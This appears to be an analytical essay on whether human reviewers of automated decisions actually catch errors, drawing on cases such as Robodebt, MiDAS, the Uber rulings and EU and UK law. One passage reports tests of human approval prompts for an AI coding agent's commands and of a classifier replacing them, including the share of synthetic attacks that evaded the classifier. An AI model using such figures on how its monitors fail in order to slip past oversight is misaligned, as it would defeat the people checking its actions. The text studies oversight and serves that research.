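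A caseload limit guarantees enough time for each file reviewed, but somebody has to decide what happens to the files above the limit. If Marta may check only 40 of 400 files a day and the office hires nobody, the other 360 must either wait or go out unreviewed. If they go out, the office has formally ended review for nine files out of ten. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the 400 files contain 20 errors. If she picks her 40 at random, they will contain two errors on average, and she will catch one or two. If the office can pick out the 40 most doubtful files, and these contain half of all the errors, she will catch about eight of the ten. She would probably catch fewer by spending a minute on every file, but no one has tested that.

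Planted errors could restore the incentive to check. Suppose only five of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, too few for checking to be worth Marta's time. If her supervisor adds eight more wrong ones, 13 of 1,008 files contain an error, or about 1.3 per cent, which is just above the 1.25 per cent threshold at which checking becomes worthwhile. The extra files would take up about an hour and a half of her 185 hours of work. This would work only if she couldn't tell the planted files from real ones and if catching planted errors brought her the same benefit as catching real ones.

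Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention, but it doesn't show that they improve it. Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers treat a missed planted error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training.

In an audit, a second person decides a sample of approved files again. Audits deal with real mistakes, but they are slow to catch an inattentive reviewer when errors are rare. If Marta approved all 1,000 files unread, five of her decisions would be wrong. An audit of 5 per cent of her files would include none of those five more than three times out of four, whereas the eight planted errors would have exposed her, because she would have missed them all. But audits can reveal kinds of error that a supervisor wouldn't have thought to plant.

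Employers could also watch for warning signs in the log, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data against staff for other purposes. Reviewers may also adapt to whatever their employer measures. If Jonas's bonus depended on catching errors his supervisor had planted, he might learn what those errors look like and search only for them.

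Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies. Breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't rely on a tired reviewer to notice that she is tired. But they require her manager to give her more time or fewer files when the results are bad, and to accept that the office will get through less work.

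## Why do organizations keep a review that no longer works?

Many managers who won't pay for a working review still keep the reviewer, even though sending the software's decisions out directly would save the few seconds she spends on each file. Even if she catches no errors, she may satisfy a law that requires human review, take the blame when a decision goes wrong, or make people more willing to use the software.

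A cursory review also costs less than a careful one. Suppose a clerk costs the benefits office 30 euros an hour. Marta's eleven minutes then cost 5.50 euros per file, and Jonas's four seconds cost about 3 cents. If the law requires only that a person confirm each suspension, Jonas meets the requirement for less than a hundredth of what Marta's review costs.

### The foreclosure affidavits of 2010

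American banks supplied signatures of this kind long before today's AI. In about half of US states, a lender has to go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. Lenders usually proved the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the facts. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC Mortgage, admitted under oath that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without personally checking their contents. That is about one a minute, assuming 21 eight-hour working days a month.

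After his testimony became widely known in autumn 2010, GMAC, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America suspended foreclosures in many states. In 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a roughly $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

Many of the borrowers had stopped paying, so Stephan's statements may often have been true even though he didn't know it, just as Jonas was right about his first file. But the courts had required someone who knew the facts, and the banks provided someone who signed without knowing them. A judge couldn't tell this from the affidavit. The practice was exposed because homeowners' lawyers questioned the signer.

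### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates a similar incentive. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people must be able to contest the decision and have a human intervene.

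Read literally, the word "solely" requires only that a person be involved. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, as Wagner did, that this is a loophole, because even nominal involvement would satisfy the wording of such a rule. European regulators' guidance rejects the literal reading but doesn't bind the courts, so whether a reviewer's signature is enough depends on how judges interpret the article.

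The EU's highest court (CJEU) dealt with a related loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave her only an outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions. If the second argument had succeeded, she might never have got a full explanation, because SCHUFA had officially decided nothing and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

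The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The test is therefore the score's effect on the result, so a bank employee's signature at the end doesn't take the score outside Article 22.

This test can't distinguish a working review from one that exists only on paper, because a careful loan officer will also refuse nearly everyone with a low score if the scores are good. That hardly matters for OQ, who would want to know how SCHUFA arrived at her score in either case.

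### The Uber and Ola rulings

A Dutch court has looked more directly at what reviewers do. Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers, and WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that Uber deactivated a driver's account after two members of its risk team agreed. A lower court accepted that people had been involved in the decisions, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this in April 2023, in one of three linked judgments on Uber and a rival, Ola. It found the reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers with a member who assisted the drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by an EU agency, agrees.

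The law firm BDK Advokati writes that the court ruled in favor of three of the four drivers in the deactivation case. The firm concludes that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts the other accounts and is closer to the lower court's view.

According to most accounts, the court required evidence that the reviewers' judgment affected the decisions, and two employees' agreement was not enough. The drivers gained mostly information. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three judgments, Metikoš (2023) says the court largely granted their requests to know how the companies' algorithms worked.

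Having no reviewer at all has cost Uber far more. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it 824,990,000 euros for automatically deactivating accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator, attributes the fine to "the complete absence of human intervention". Uber says its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal, according to a Reuters report in Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*.

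Uber's fine doesn't show how severely the Dutch regulator would punish a company whose reviewers approve everything. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the regulator's 2025 draft guidance requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when warranted. Unless regulators also impose large fines for nominal review, a company may reasonably see employing a few people to click through approvals as a cheap way to reduce its risk of a fine.

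That incentive could weaken if the law changes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. PPC Land reports that the new text would let an organization fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it. Fewer companies would then need a reviewer for legal reasons, but the proposal would not make reviewers read the files.

### The AI Act and Britain's new test

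The EU's AI Act requires more than the literal wording of Article 22. Its Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

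These rules require a capable reviewer, but not proof that she uses her abilities. The benefits office could show an inspector Jonas's training certificate and his working "reject" button. The inspector might answer that oversight isn't effective if Jonas never presses it, but the Act doesn't settle the argument by setting a share of errors he must catch. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, the Act requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Uber case suggests that adding a second reviewer doesn't guarantee effective oversight either.

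Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, gives December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies and complains that nobody says how to comply or who the person should be. The complaint is a little unfair, because the Act lists what the person must be able to do, but a company can't tell from the list how many files that person may be given per day.

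Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act puts into law a requirement for meaningful involvement that regulators had previously stated only in guidance. It doesn't define how much involvement is enough, though ministers can add detail through regulations.

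The same Act also allows more automation. Unless a decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records, a British organization can generally automate it if it informs the people affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It has less to gain from a nominal reviewer than an organization in the EU, because it can often legally drop the reviewer and provide a person only for those who object.

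### American laws on doctors' decisions

Several US states have passed laws to keep software from refusing medical care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. An AI tool that helps with such decisions must consider the patient's own medical circumstances and may not rely only on data about groups. The law mainly requires that a person make the decision, though it also requires that the person be suitably qualified and have better evidence.

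Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, is more explicit about what the reviewer must do. Before an insurer denies a claim, or a request for advance approval of treatment, as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the case individually. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

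Arizona law requires doctors to use their own judgment as well as sign the denial. But it sets no minimum time for a review, and the record of a careful denial may look the same as the record of a careless one. The stricter wording may therefore change little unless a state insurance regulator tests how doctors apply it.

### The nearest person takes the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a person who works with an automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*. The front of a car crumples in a crash to reduce harm to the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to a failure can take the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it.

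One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and received much of the blame, although other people had designed the control panel. Elish allows that a crumple zone may arise unintentionally, so an employer that benefits from one didn't necessarily hire anyone to take the blame.

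Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies that produced the system blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the detective and his commanding officer had been disciplined. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

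If that figure is right, 24 of every 25 matches were false. The detective should have checked this match, and Green agrees that he could have been more thorough. But the department's leaders had chosen a tool that was almost always wrong and relied on investigators to catch nearly every error. Punishing one detective for a poor check doesn't settle whether the leaders should have bought the tool.

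An organization can also take credit for the software while it works. According to Green, Austria's public employment service praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, then called it only a "second opinion" when the public became concerned.

Blame doesn't always fall on the reviewer. Patients sued Cigna rather than the doctors who signed their denials, and the Dutch authority fined Uber rather than its staff. Employers are often liable for what employees do at work, so blaming a reviewer may protect an organization's reputation without saving it much money. The reviewer may also pass the blame on, as Albright suggests judges do. The office could tell a man who lost his rent money that a clerk had made the decision, and the clerk could tell him that she had followed the system.

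### A button that makes people choose the algorithm

People may also be more willing to use an algorithm if they can correct it. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this in 2021 with 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and summarize the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from either a person or a statistical model.

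The researchers had picked human estimates that almost matched the model's. They told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average, with errors of 15 to 20 percentiles. (A student at the 60th percentile did better than about 60 per cent of test-takers.) Any preference for one source therefore had little to do with how good its advice was.

Students chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time when they had to accept its estimate as it was, and about 73 per cent of the time when they could adjust it. They were also more confident in their predictions when they could adjust the estimate, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worse estimates, they tended to change them by less.

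People are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its estimates. But on average, a student who had that option and left every estimate alone would have done better than one who made the usual adjustments. An organization that wants staff to use its software might therefore be able to offer a review that is only nominal and gain the extra acceptance without losing accuracy.

That conclusion depends on the task. The students had only a short profile and no payslip or medical record that could expose a serious mistake, so they had little chance of improving on the model. The experiment also measured whether the people making the predictions would choose an algorithm over another person, but not what the people whose scores they were predicting would prefer. A benefits claimant might feel differently about a clerk who can change a decision but never does.

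### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Green thinks this kind of reassurance does harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He argues that people usually can't provide the protection these policies promise, and that the promise makes governments and the public too comfortable with bad software.

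One of Green's examples is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in such programs, but allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in using scores that are not allowed to change any sentence, since they can improve sentencing only by changing some.

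The contradiction is less sharp than he suggests, since a score can be one of several factors and still not change the outcome of a particular case. But his broader criticism holds. If the court doubted that the scores were sound, it needed evidence that judges could recognize the bad ones, and it only assumed that they could.

Green would make agencies produce that evidence before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to show that the software is good enough and suits the decision. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, because a reviewer can't fix a practice that is unjust even when the software works. If a person will oversee the software, the agency would also have to show that people can do so and that their oversight improves decisions. It could start with quick experiments on members of the public, then test the staff who would use the system, and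 keep monitoring them after the launch.

The agency would then publish its case, and it would need approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for city governments is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments must get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Under these rules, before the benefits office could rely on its clerks as a safeguard, it would have to test whether they catch files like number 4460. The result would mean little if the clerks reviewed forty files a day in the test and four hundred after the launch, so later monitoring matters at least as much as the test. If the clerks failed, the office could improve the software, reduce the caseload or abandon the plan, but it could no longer cite the "confirm" button as a safeguard.

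The proposal could also keep useful software out. Green's default in most situations is for people to decide alone, without having to prove that they decide well. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges made worse decisions than the software would have. If agencies had to meet a high standard of proof only when they introduce an algorithm, they might stay with less accurate human decisions. A fairer test would compare the software alone, the staff alone and the two together by the same standard.

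Green also claims that even effective oversight would give algorithms undeserved legitimacy. This is convincing when using an algorithm would be wrong no matter how accurate it was. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary benefits check, because if clerks catch most of the software's mistakes, the public has good reason to trust the arrangement more.

### Is a nominal reviewer better than none?

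A reviewer can be useful in ways other than catching errors, so a low catch rate may not settle whether to keep her. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize lawmakers for a habit they call "slap a human in it". They attribute it to what they call the *MABA-MABA trap*, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice something an algorithm does badly, add a person who should do it well, and forget that combining the two creates new problems. A person who is good at reading payslips may be useless when she has to read four hundred a day after seeing the software's decision on each.

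They want lawmakers to say what the person is for and to regulate the person and the software as one system. The person may be there to correct errors, justify a decision, respect the dignity of whoever it affects, answer for the result, slow the process down, or simply keep a job for a human being. Jonas does almost nothing for most of these aims. Four seconds hardly slow anything down, and he can't explain to a claimant why he stopped her money. He does keep his job, and the office can name him as the person responsible, though that may only mean he takes the blame when the system fails.

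A defender of nominal review could reply that it keeps real review possible. As long as the rules require a person's judgment, people can complain that they didn't get it. Homeowners' lawyers could challenge Stephan's affidavits because courts still required someone with knowledge to sign them, and the banks had to stop and deal with the problem. Real review may also be easy to restore. If the benefits office discovers a fault in its software, it can cut Jonas's queue to forty files the next day and tell him to open the payslips. An office that had dismissed its clerks would first have to hire and train new ones, and perhaps change its rules.

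This is a reasonable argument against abolishing the role quickly, but an appeal doesn't require a reviewer at the first stage. The office could let the software decide and give Marta only the cases in which a claimant objects. She would have more time for each, but she would never see uncontested mistakes, and a claimant's payments might stop before she reviewed the case. Many people also don't know that they can object. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions.

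In the EU, a nominal reviewer can make decisions harder to appeal. Article 22 gives people a right to human intervention only when a decision counts as automated. If the office persuades a court that Jonas decides the cases, claimants lose that right, and they may have to show that his review was symbolic to regain it. Other laws may still let them appeal, as public benefits law often does, but a driver for a private platform may have fewer alternatives.

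Reviving a review also requires people who still know how to do it. If Jonas has pressed "confirm" for five years, he may no longer remember how to treat late wages. To keep him able to step in, the office would need to have him decide some files without the software, as the EDPS checklist recommends.

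## Does review usually stop working before it is formally removed?

An organization may formally remove human review after reviewers have stopped changing any decisions, and the removal then has little effect. If that is the usual order, people who want to protect human judgment should pay attention to reviewers' caseloads and incentives long before the rules change. But some organizations have abolished reviews that were still correcting mistakes.

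The claim is that in most organizations that abolish human approval, the catch rate had already fallen close to zero. To make this testable, "close to zero" needs a number, say below 10 per cent in the six months before the rules changed. The benefits office's decision to let suspensions go out overnight would support the claim if its clerks had been catching 3 of every 100 wrong ones, and count against it if they had been catching 60. Showing that the rate fell also requires an earlier measurement. Former employees say Cigna's doctors never checked the PxDx denials. If that is true and Cigna abolished the doctors' signatures, the catch rate would have been low from the start rather than having fallen.

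Even if review has usually stopped working before it is formally removed, its failure may not make removal more likely. Suppose 60 of 100 benefits offices have a review that exists only on paper and 40 have a working one. Over five years, 12 of the 60 and 8 of the 40 abolish their review. Most of the 20 removals were therefore in offices where review existed only on paper, but those offices were no more likely to abolish it, since a fifth of each group did so.

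### Five sequences

| Sequence | Case | Software adopted | First evidence of nominal review | Formal removal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, then removed | Claude Code prompts | Before March 2026 | March 2026 | August 2026, as the default | A classifier checks most actions |
| Nominal and kept | Cigna's PxDx | By 2014 | 2022 documents, published in 2023 | None | Lawsuit undecided |
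| Nominal and kept (alleged) | UnitedHealth's nH Predict | 2019 | 2023 | None | Lawsuit undecided |
| Removed while review still worked | Robodebt, Australia | 2004 (matching), 2015 (averaging) | None before removal | July 2015 to September 2016 | Government cancelled the averaged debts |
| Removed, earlier review unmeasured | MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 | None | October 2013, for some cases | Staff decide again since August 2015 |
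| Nominal, then software abolished | Polish job centres | 2014 | 2015 | None | Software scrapped by December 2019 |
| Review still active | Allegheny hotline | August 2016 | None up to December 2017 | None | Workers often departed from the score |
| Review still active | Judges in a mid-Atlantic city | By October 2016 | None up to March 2020 | None | Most judges did worse than the software |
| Disputed | Lavender, Israel | October 2023 | Officers' accounts, 2024 | October 2023, according to officers | Military denies the account |

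Only cases in which review was formally removed bear directly on the claim, and of these Claude Code fits it best. Even there, testers caught 13.6 per cent of the planted commands overall, which is above the 10 per cent line. The rate fell below that line late in long sessions, to about 5 per cent. Anthropic published no earlier test of this kind, so the catch rate may always have been low.

Some cases don't fit any of the sequences. Spanish police and Catalan prison staff keep about 95 per cent of their software's ratings, but nobody can say whether their review works without knowing what share of the wrong ratings they catch. The software company that He and colleagues studied began approving some code automatically after human review had declined, but it never measured how many faults the reviewers caught.

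### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, paid benefits through a programme called Centrelink. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes how the department looked for overpayments before automating the work. Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. From 2004, software compared the income people declared to Centrelink with what their employers reported to the tax office. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious.

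An officer read the file and contacted the person. If that didn't explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. About one investigation in five ended without a debt, so the officers were doing much more than signing off on cases, although this figure doesn't show how many mistaken debts they let through.

The department dropped these checks to process more cases and save money, not because they had stopped working. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, quotes an internal email from November 2014 that proposed calculating debts automatically, "without verification from employers". The matching had picked out 260,000 people for the latest financial year, but the department had enough staff to review only about 30,000. A manager expected the change to save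 nearly a billion dollars over four years.

The new method spread a person's income evenly over the period her employer had reported, which was often the whole tax year. Suppose a student earns $26,000 between July and December, then stops work and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those months. Averaging the $26,000 over 26 fortnights gives her an income of $1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system then records $1,000 a fortnight as undeclared income and calculates that she must repay some of her benefits. She could correct the figures online if she got the letter, understood it and still had her payslips. An officer with the employer's records would have seen when she stopped work.

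The department had warnings. In November 2014 policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, wrote that averaging was inconsistent with legislation that assessed income fortnight by fortnight. That month the Department of Human Services' own staff applied averaging to cases from 2010–11, and 94 per cent came out as overpayments. Officers had been finding debts in only about 80 per cent of their investigations, even though they chose the most suspicious ones. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap was a good reason to investigate. Another internal document recorded that averaging made debts 13 per cent larger.

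A Cabinet committee approved the plan in March 2015. The proposal it saw did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the department would not change how it assessed income, according to the overview of a later Royal Commission (a public inquiry), reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

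In the first of the removal's two steps, from July 2015, staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. They talked to the people who replied, but if someone didn't reply they could raise a debt from the tax data alone. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. The new rules no longer required staff to check with the employer, but an observer that year would have seen officers processing files and might have thought that haste was making a working review nominal. The Israeli officers give a similar account of Lavender. They say the army first allowed them to skip the checks, which left only the 20-second approval. In both cases people stayed at their desks after the requirement to check was formally removed, so the change could be mistaken for a lapse in practice.

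The online system took over in September 2016, and the department was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, the number of cases its officers used to investigate in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online system.

Averaging almost always got some fortnights wrong. An analysis of government data for the Royal Commission, which its author summarizes on the policy website Austaxpolicy, found that few benefit recipients with earnings earned a stable amount all year. The share ranged from under 3 per cent of those on youth payments to between 5 and 10 per cent of those on parenting payments. These figures don't give an error rate for the debts, because a wrong figure for one fortnight may change a debt very little, and Glenn notes that averaging worked in some people's favour.

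Glenn also found that about 20 per cent of the new cases ended without a debt after contact with the person, about the same share as before, and took this as a sign of consistency. But the officers had investigated only the most suspicious discrepancies, while the online system also handled weaker ones, so more of its cases should have ended without a debt. The unchanged rate could mean that averaging was producing debts an officer would have dismissed.

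Some of the debts shrank once people were reviewing them again. One woman with several casual jobs received a demand for $4,386, which a manual reassessment reduced to $508. She had complained to the Ombudsman, so her case may not be typical. In September 2019, the government's senior legal adviser concluded that aspects of income averaging did not comply with the law. The government then stopped raising debts solely from averaged income, cancelled all earlier demands that had relied on it, and repaid the money.

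Robodebt had humans in the loop during the year when staff applied averaging by hand, but they, like the automated system, could raise a debt without asking the employer for records. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the Royal Commission called the removal of human intervention a key factor in the harm. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Restoring the staff without restoring the employer check would have left many of the same debts in place.

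### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency removed people from decisions about fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and set penalties. The program flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

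The program had decided more than 20,000 of these cases alone. In roughly 28,000 others, it had identified the suspected fraud but staff had some involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 2016 the agency reviewed the computer-only cases and found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings, or more than 18,000, were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) also applies the 93 per cent figure to decisions made by the computer. Because the agency reviewed the cases itself, this figure doesn't depend on who complained, unlike the 90 per cent of UnitedHealth appeals that patients won.

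The natural comparison is the error rate in the other 28,000 cases, which the agency was still reviewing in May 2017. If staff had approved whatever the program flagged, the rate of false findings in their cases should be about the same as in the computer's. A much lower rate would suggest that staff had been stopping some false findings, unless the agency had given them cases in which fraud was more likely from the start.

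MiDAS is a clear case of human review being removed directly, but it is weak evidence against the claim that review usually stops working first. Bridge Michigan reports that its designers meant it to operate without human oversight, so in the computer-only cases there was no period in which staff gradually stopped checking its findings. But the agency's review covers only cases from October 2013 onwards, so it can't show whether the staff who decided fraud cases before then were catching false accusations or had already become careless.

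Since August 2015, trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case, contacting the worker or employer when they need more information. Under the new procedure, as the agency describes it, staff do more than press a button, but only a recheck of their findings could show how many false accusations they stop. A state audit in April 2016 still found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17. The agency had repaid $5.4 million by December 2016, and Michigan later paid $20 million to settle a class action.

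### When agreement looks like proof

Nominal review could also lead to its own removal, because a high approval rate can be mistaken for evidence that the software is accurate. A manager who sees that clerks accept 99 per cent of the software's recommendations might conclude that it is right 99 per cent of the time and stop requiring their approval. But a clerk who approves everything will agree with the software whether it is wrong in one case out of a hundred or in half of them.

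More realistically, suppose Marta's acceptance rate rises from 95 to 99.3 per cent, so that she now rejects 7 files in 1,000. At least two different changes could produce that number:

| In 1,000 files | Marta has stopped reading most files | The software has improved |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong ones she rejects | 5 | 4 |
| Right ones she rejects | 2 | 3 |
| Acceptance rate | 99.3 per cent | 99.3 per cent |
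| Mistakes left with Marta | 47 | 4 |
| Mistakes left without Marta | 50 | 5 |

The manager is partly right, because removing Marta would add only three mistakes in one case and one in the other. But he is wrong to conclude that the software must be good. If Marta has stopped reading, a lighter caseload might let her catch 40 of the 50 errors, as she used to. Once he abolishes her approval, the office also loses the few rejections that might have made someone suspicious.

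AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that clerks in Polish job centres changed fewer than one in a hundred of the profiling software's results, yet 44 per cent of local offices in a government evaluation called the profiling useless in their daily work. The low rate of changes was therefore not a sign that staff approved of the tool. The government eventually abolished the software, rather than the clerks' power to change its results, after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified which data the tool could use.

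None of the removals in the table is known to have been based on this argument, though the danger is easy to see in theory. Robodebt's planners cited a lack of staff. Anthropic took its users' 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that they were clicking carelessly, not as proof that the agent was right.

### Testing the reviewer before removing her

Anthropic also tested the reviewers with planted commands. These tests are a much better basis for removing the reviewers, because a low score could not be explained by an excellent agent giving them nothing to reject.

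Comparing an automated replacement with the existing human review has a weakness if that review has already stopped working. Anthropic asked whether automatic mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". A classifier that caught only 30 per cent of dangerous commands would have passed that test. Anthropic's classifier caught 89 per cent, far more than the test required, but another company could use a neglected review to justify a poor replacement. A fairer test would add a third group of reviewers who see only a few prompts and have time to read them.

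Anthropic also tested the classifier against synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Safety wasn't the only motive for the change to automatic mode. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted it submit about 25 per cent more pull requests.

Many users had also removed the review before Anthropic did. By the summer of 2026, 62 per cent had at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. The share with a standing permission for such commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These users' catch rate just before they changed their settings is unknown.

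Australia could have run a direct test with little extra work, because its officers had already collected employers' records for thousands of cases. The department could have applied averaging to those cases and counted how often the result matched the debt an officer had calculated from the records. The Royal Commission found that the department instead launched the online system in full without properly evaluating either the pilot or the year of manual averaging.

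### Why "usually" can't be established yet

Known cases are a poor sample of all removals because most came to light through a scandal or a company's own announcement. When an office drops a reviewer who was catching nothing, it makes roughly the same wrong decisions as before, and nobody has a new reason to complain. If the reviewer was catching errors, those errors now reach people, who may go to a journalist or a lawyer.

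Suppose human review was formally removed in 1,000 cases, and in 700 of them it had already stopped working. If 1 per cent of those 700 removals and 10 per cent of the other 300 became scandals, the public would hear of 7 and 30 respectively. In about four out of five known cases, review would have been working until it was removed, although it had already stopped working in 70 per cent of all removals.

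Company announcements probably overstate how often review stops working before it is removed. A company that finds its reviewers careless can publish the result to justify automation, while one that removes good reviewers to save money has little reason to publish the share of errors they caught.

Many removals may leave no public record. A manager can remove review in an afternoon by changing a setting, and even the document that took Robodebt through Cabinet left out the crucial change. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that government departments disclose on their websites where they use automated decision-making, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit it. These measures would make removals easier to find, but they wouldn't show how well staff had reviewed decisions beforehand.

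To settle this, researchers would have to choose organizations before anyone knew which of them would abolish review. They might follow 400 benefits offices, insurers and lenders for five years and record every change in rules or settings. Every six months, independent staff would decide a sample of old files again, without seeing the software's recommendation, to find out how many errors the reviewers had caught. The study would need to use old files because planting errors in new ones might make reviewers more careful.

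If one in ten of the study's 400 organizations abolished review, there would be 40 removals. Suppose the catch rate was below 10 per cent before 28 of them. If the true share were only half, chance would produce a result that high less than one time in a hundred. Seven out of ten removals would be much weaker evidence, because chance would produce seven or more about one time in six. A comparison with the organizations that kept review would show whether reviews with such low catch rates were more likely to be abolished.

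A quicker study could use organizations that have abolished review but kept their old files. Researchers would sample decisions from the last six months before the change and have competent people decide them again. This would work for benefit claims, where a payslip from three years ago still shows what someone earned, but an employer that no longer needs a reviewer may not keep the evidence the reviewer was supposed to read.

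## Does a system's reliability decide when human judgment is removed?

Many people expect organizations to remove human judgment once software is reliable enough to work without it. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, heard this from several of the 18 senior software practitioners they interviewed. A consultant on underwater robots for energy companies said that people must always be in the loop at the start, but that his industry can "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows.

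On a rival view, the removal of human judgment depends on the number of cases, the cost of checking them and who suffers from the mistakes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions that see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will rationally get rid of it. The paper sets this around 2049, when AI is far more capable than today's. But Australia's benefits agency reasoned in much the same way in 2014, when it had too few officers to review the cases its software picked out.

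Both views predict that people will check less as software improves, so a reliable system without reviewers is evidence for neither. The views differ on software that is often wrong, which should keep its reviewers if reliability decides but may lose them if cost and liability decide.

### What a check is worth to the organization

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the chance that a real check reveals an error, *L* the loss from one wrong decision, *s* the share of that loss that the organization itself bears, and *C* the cost of a real check. A working review pays for the organization when

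e·d·s·L > C

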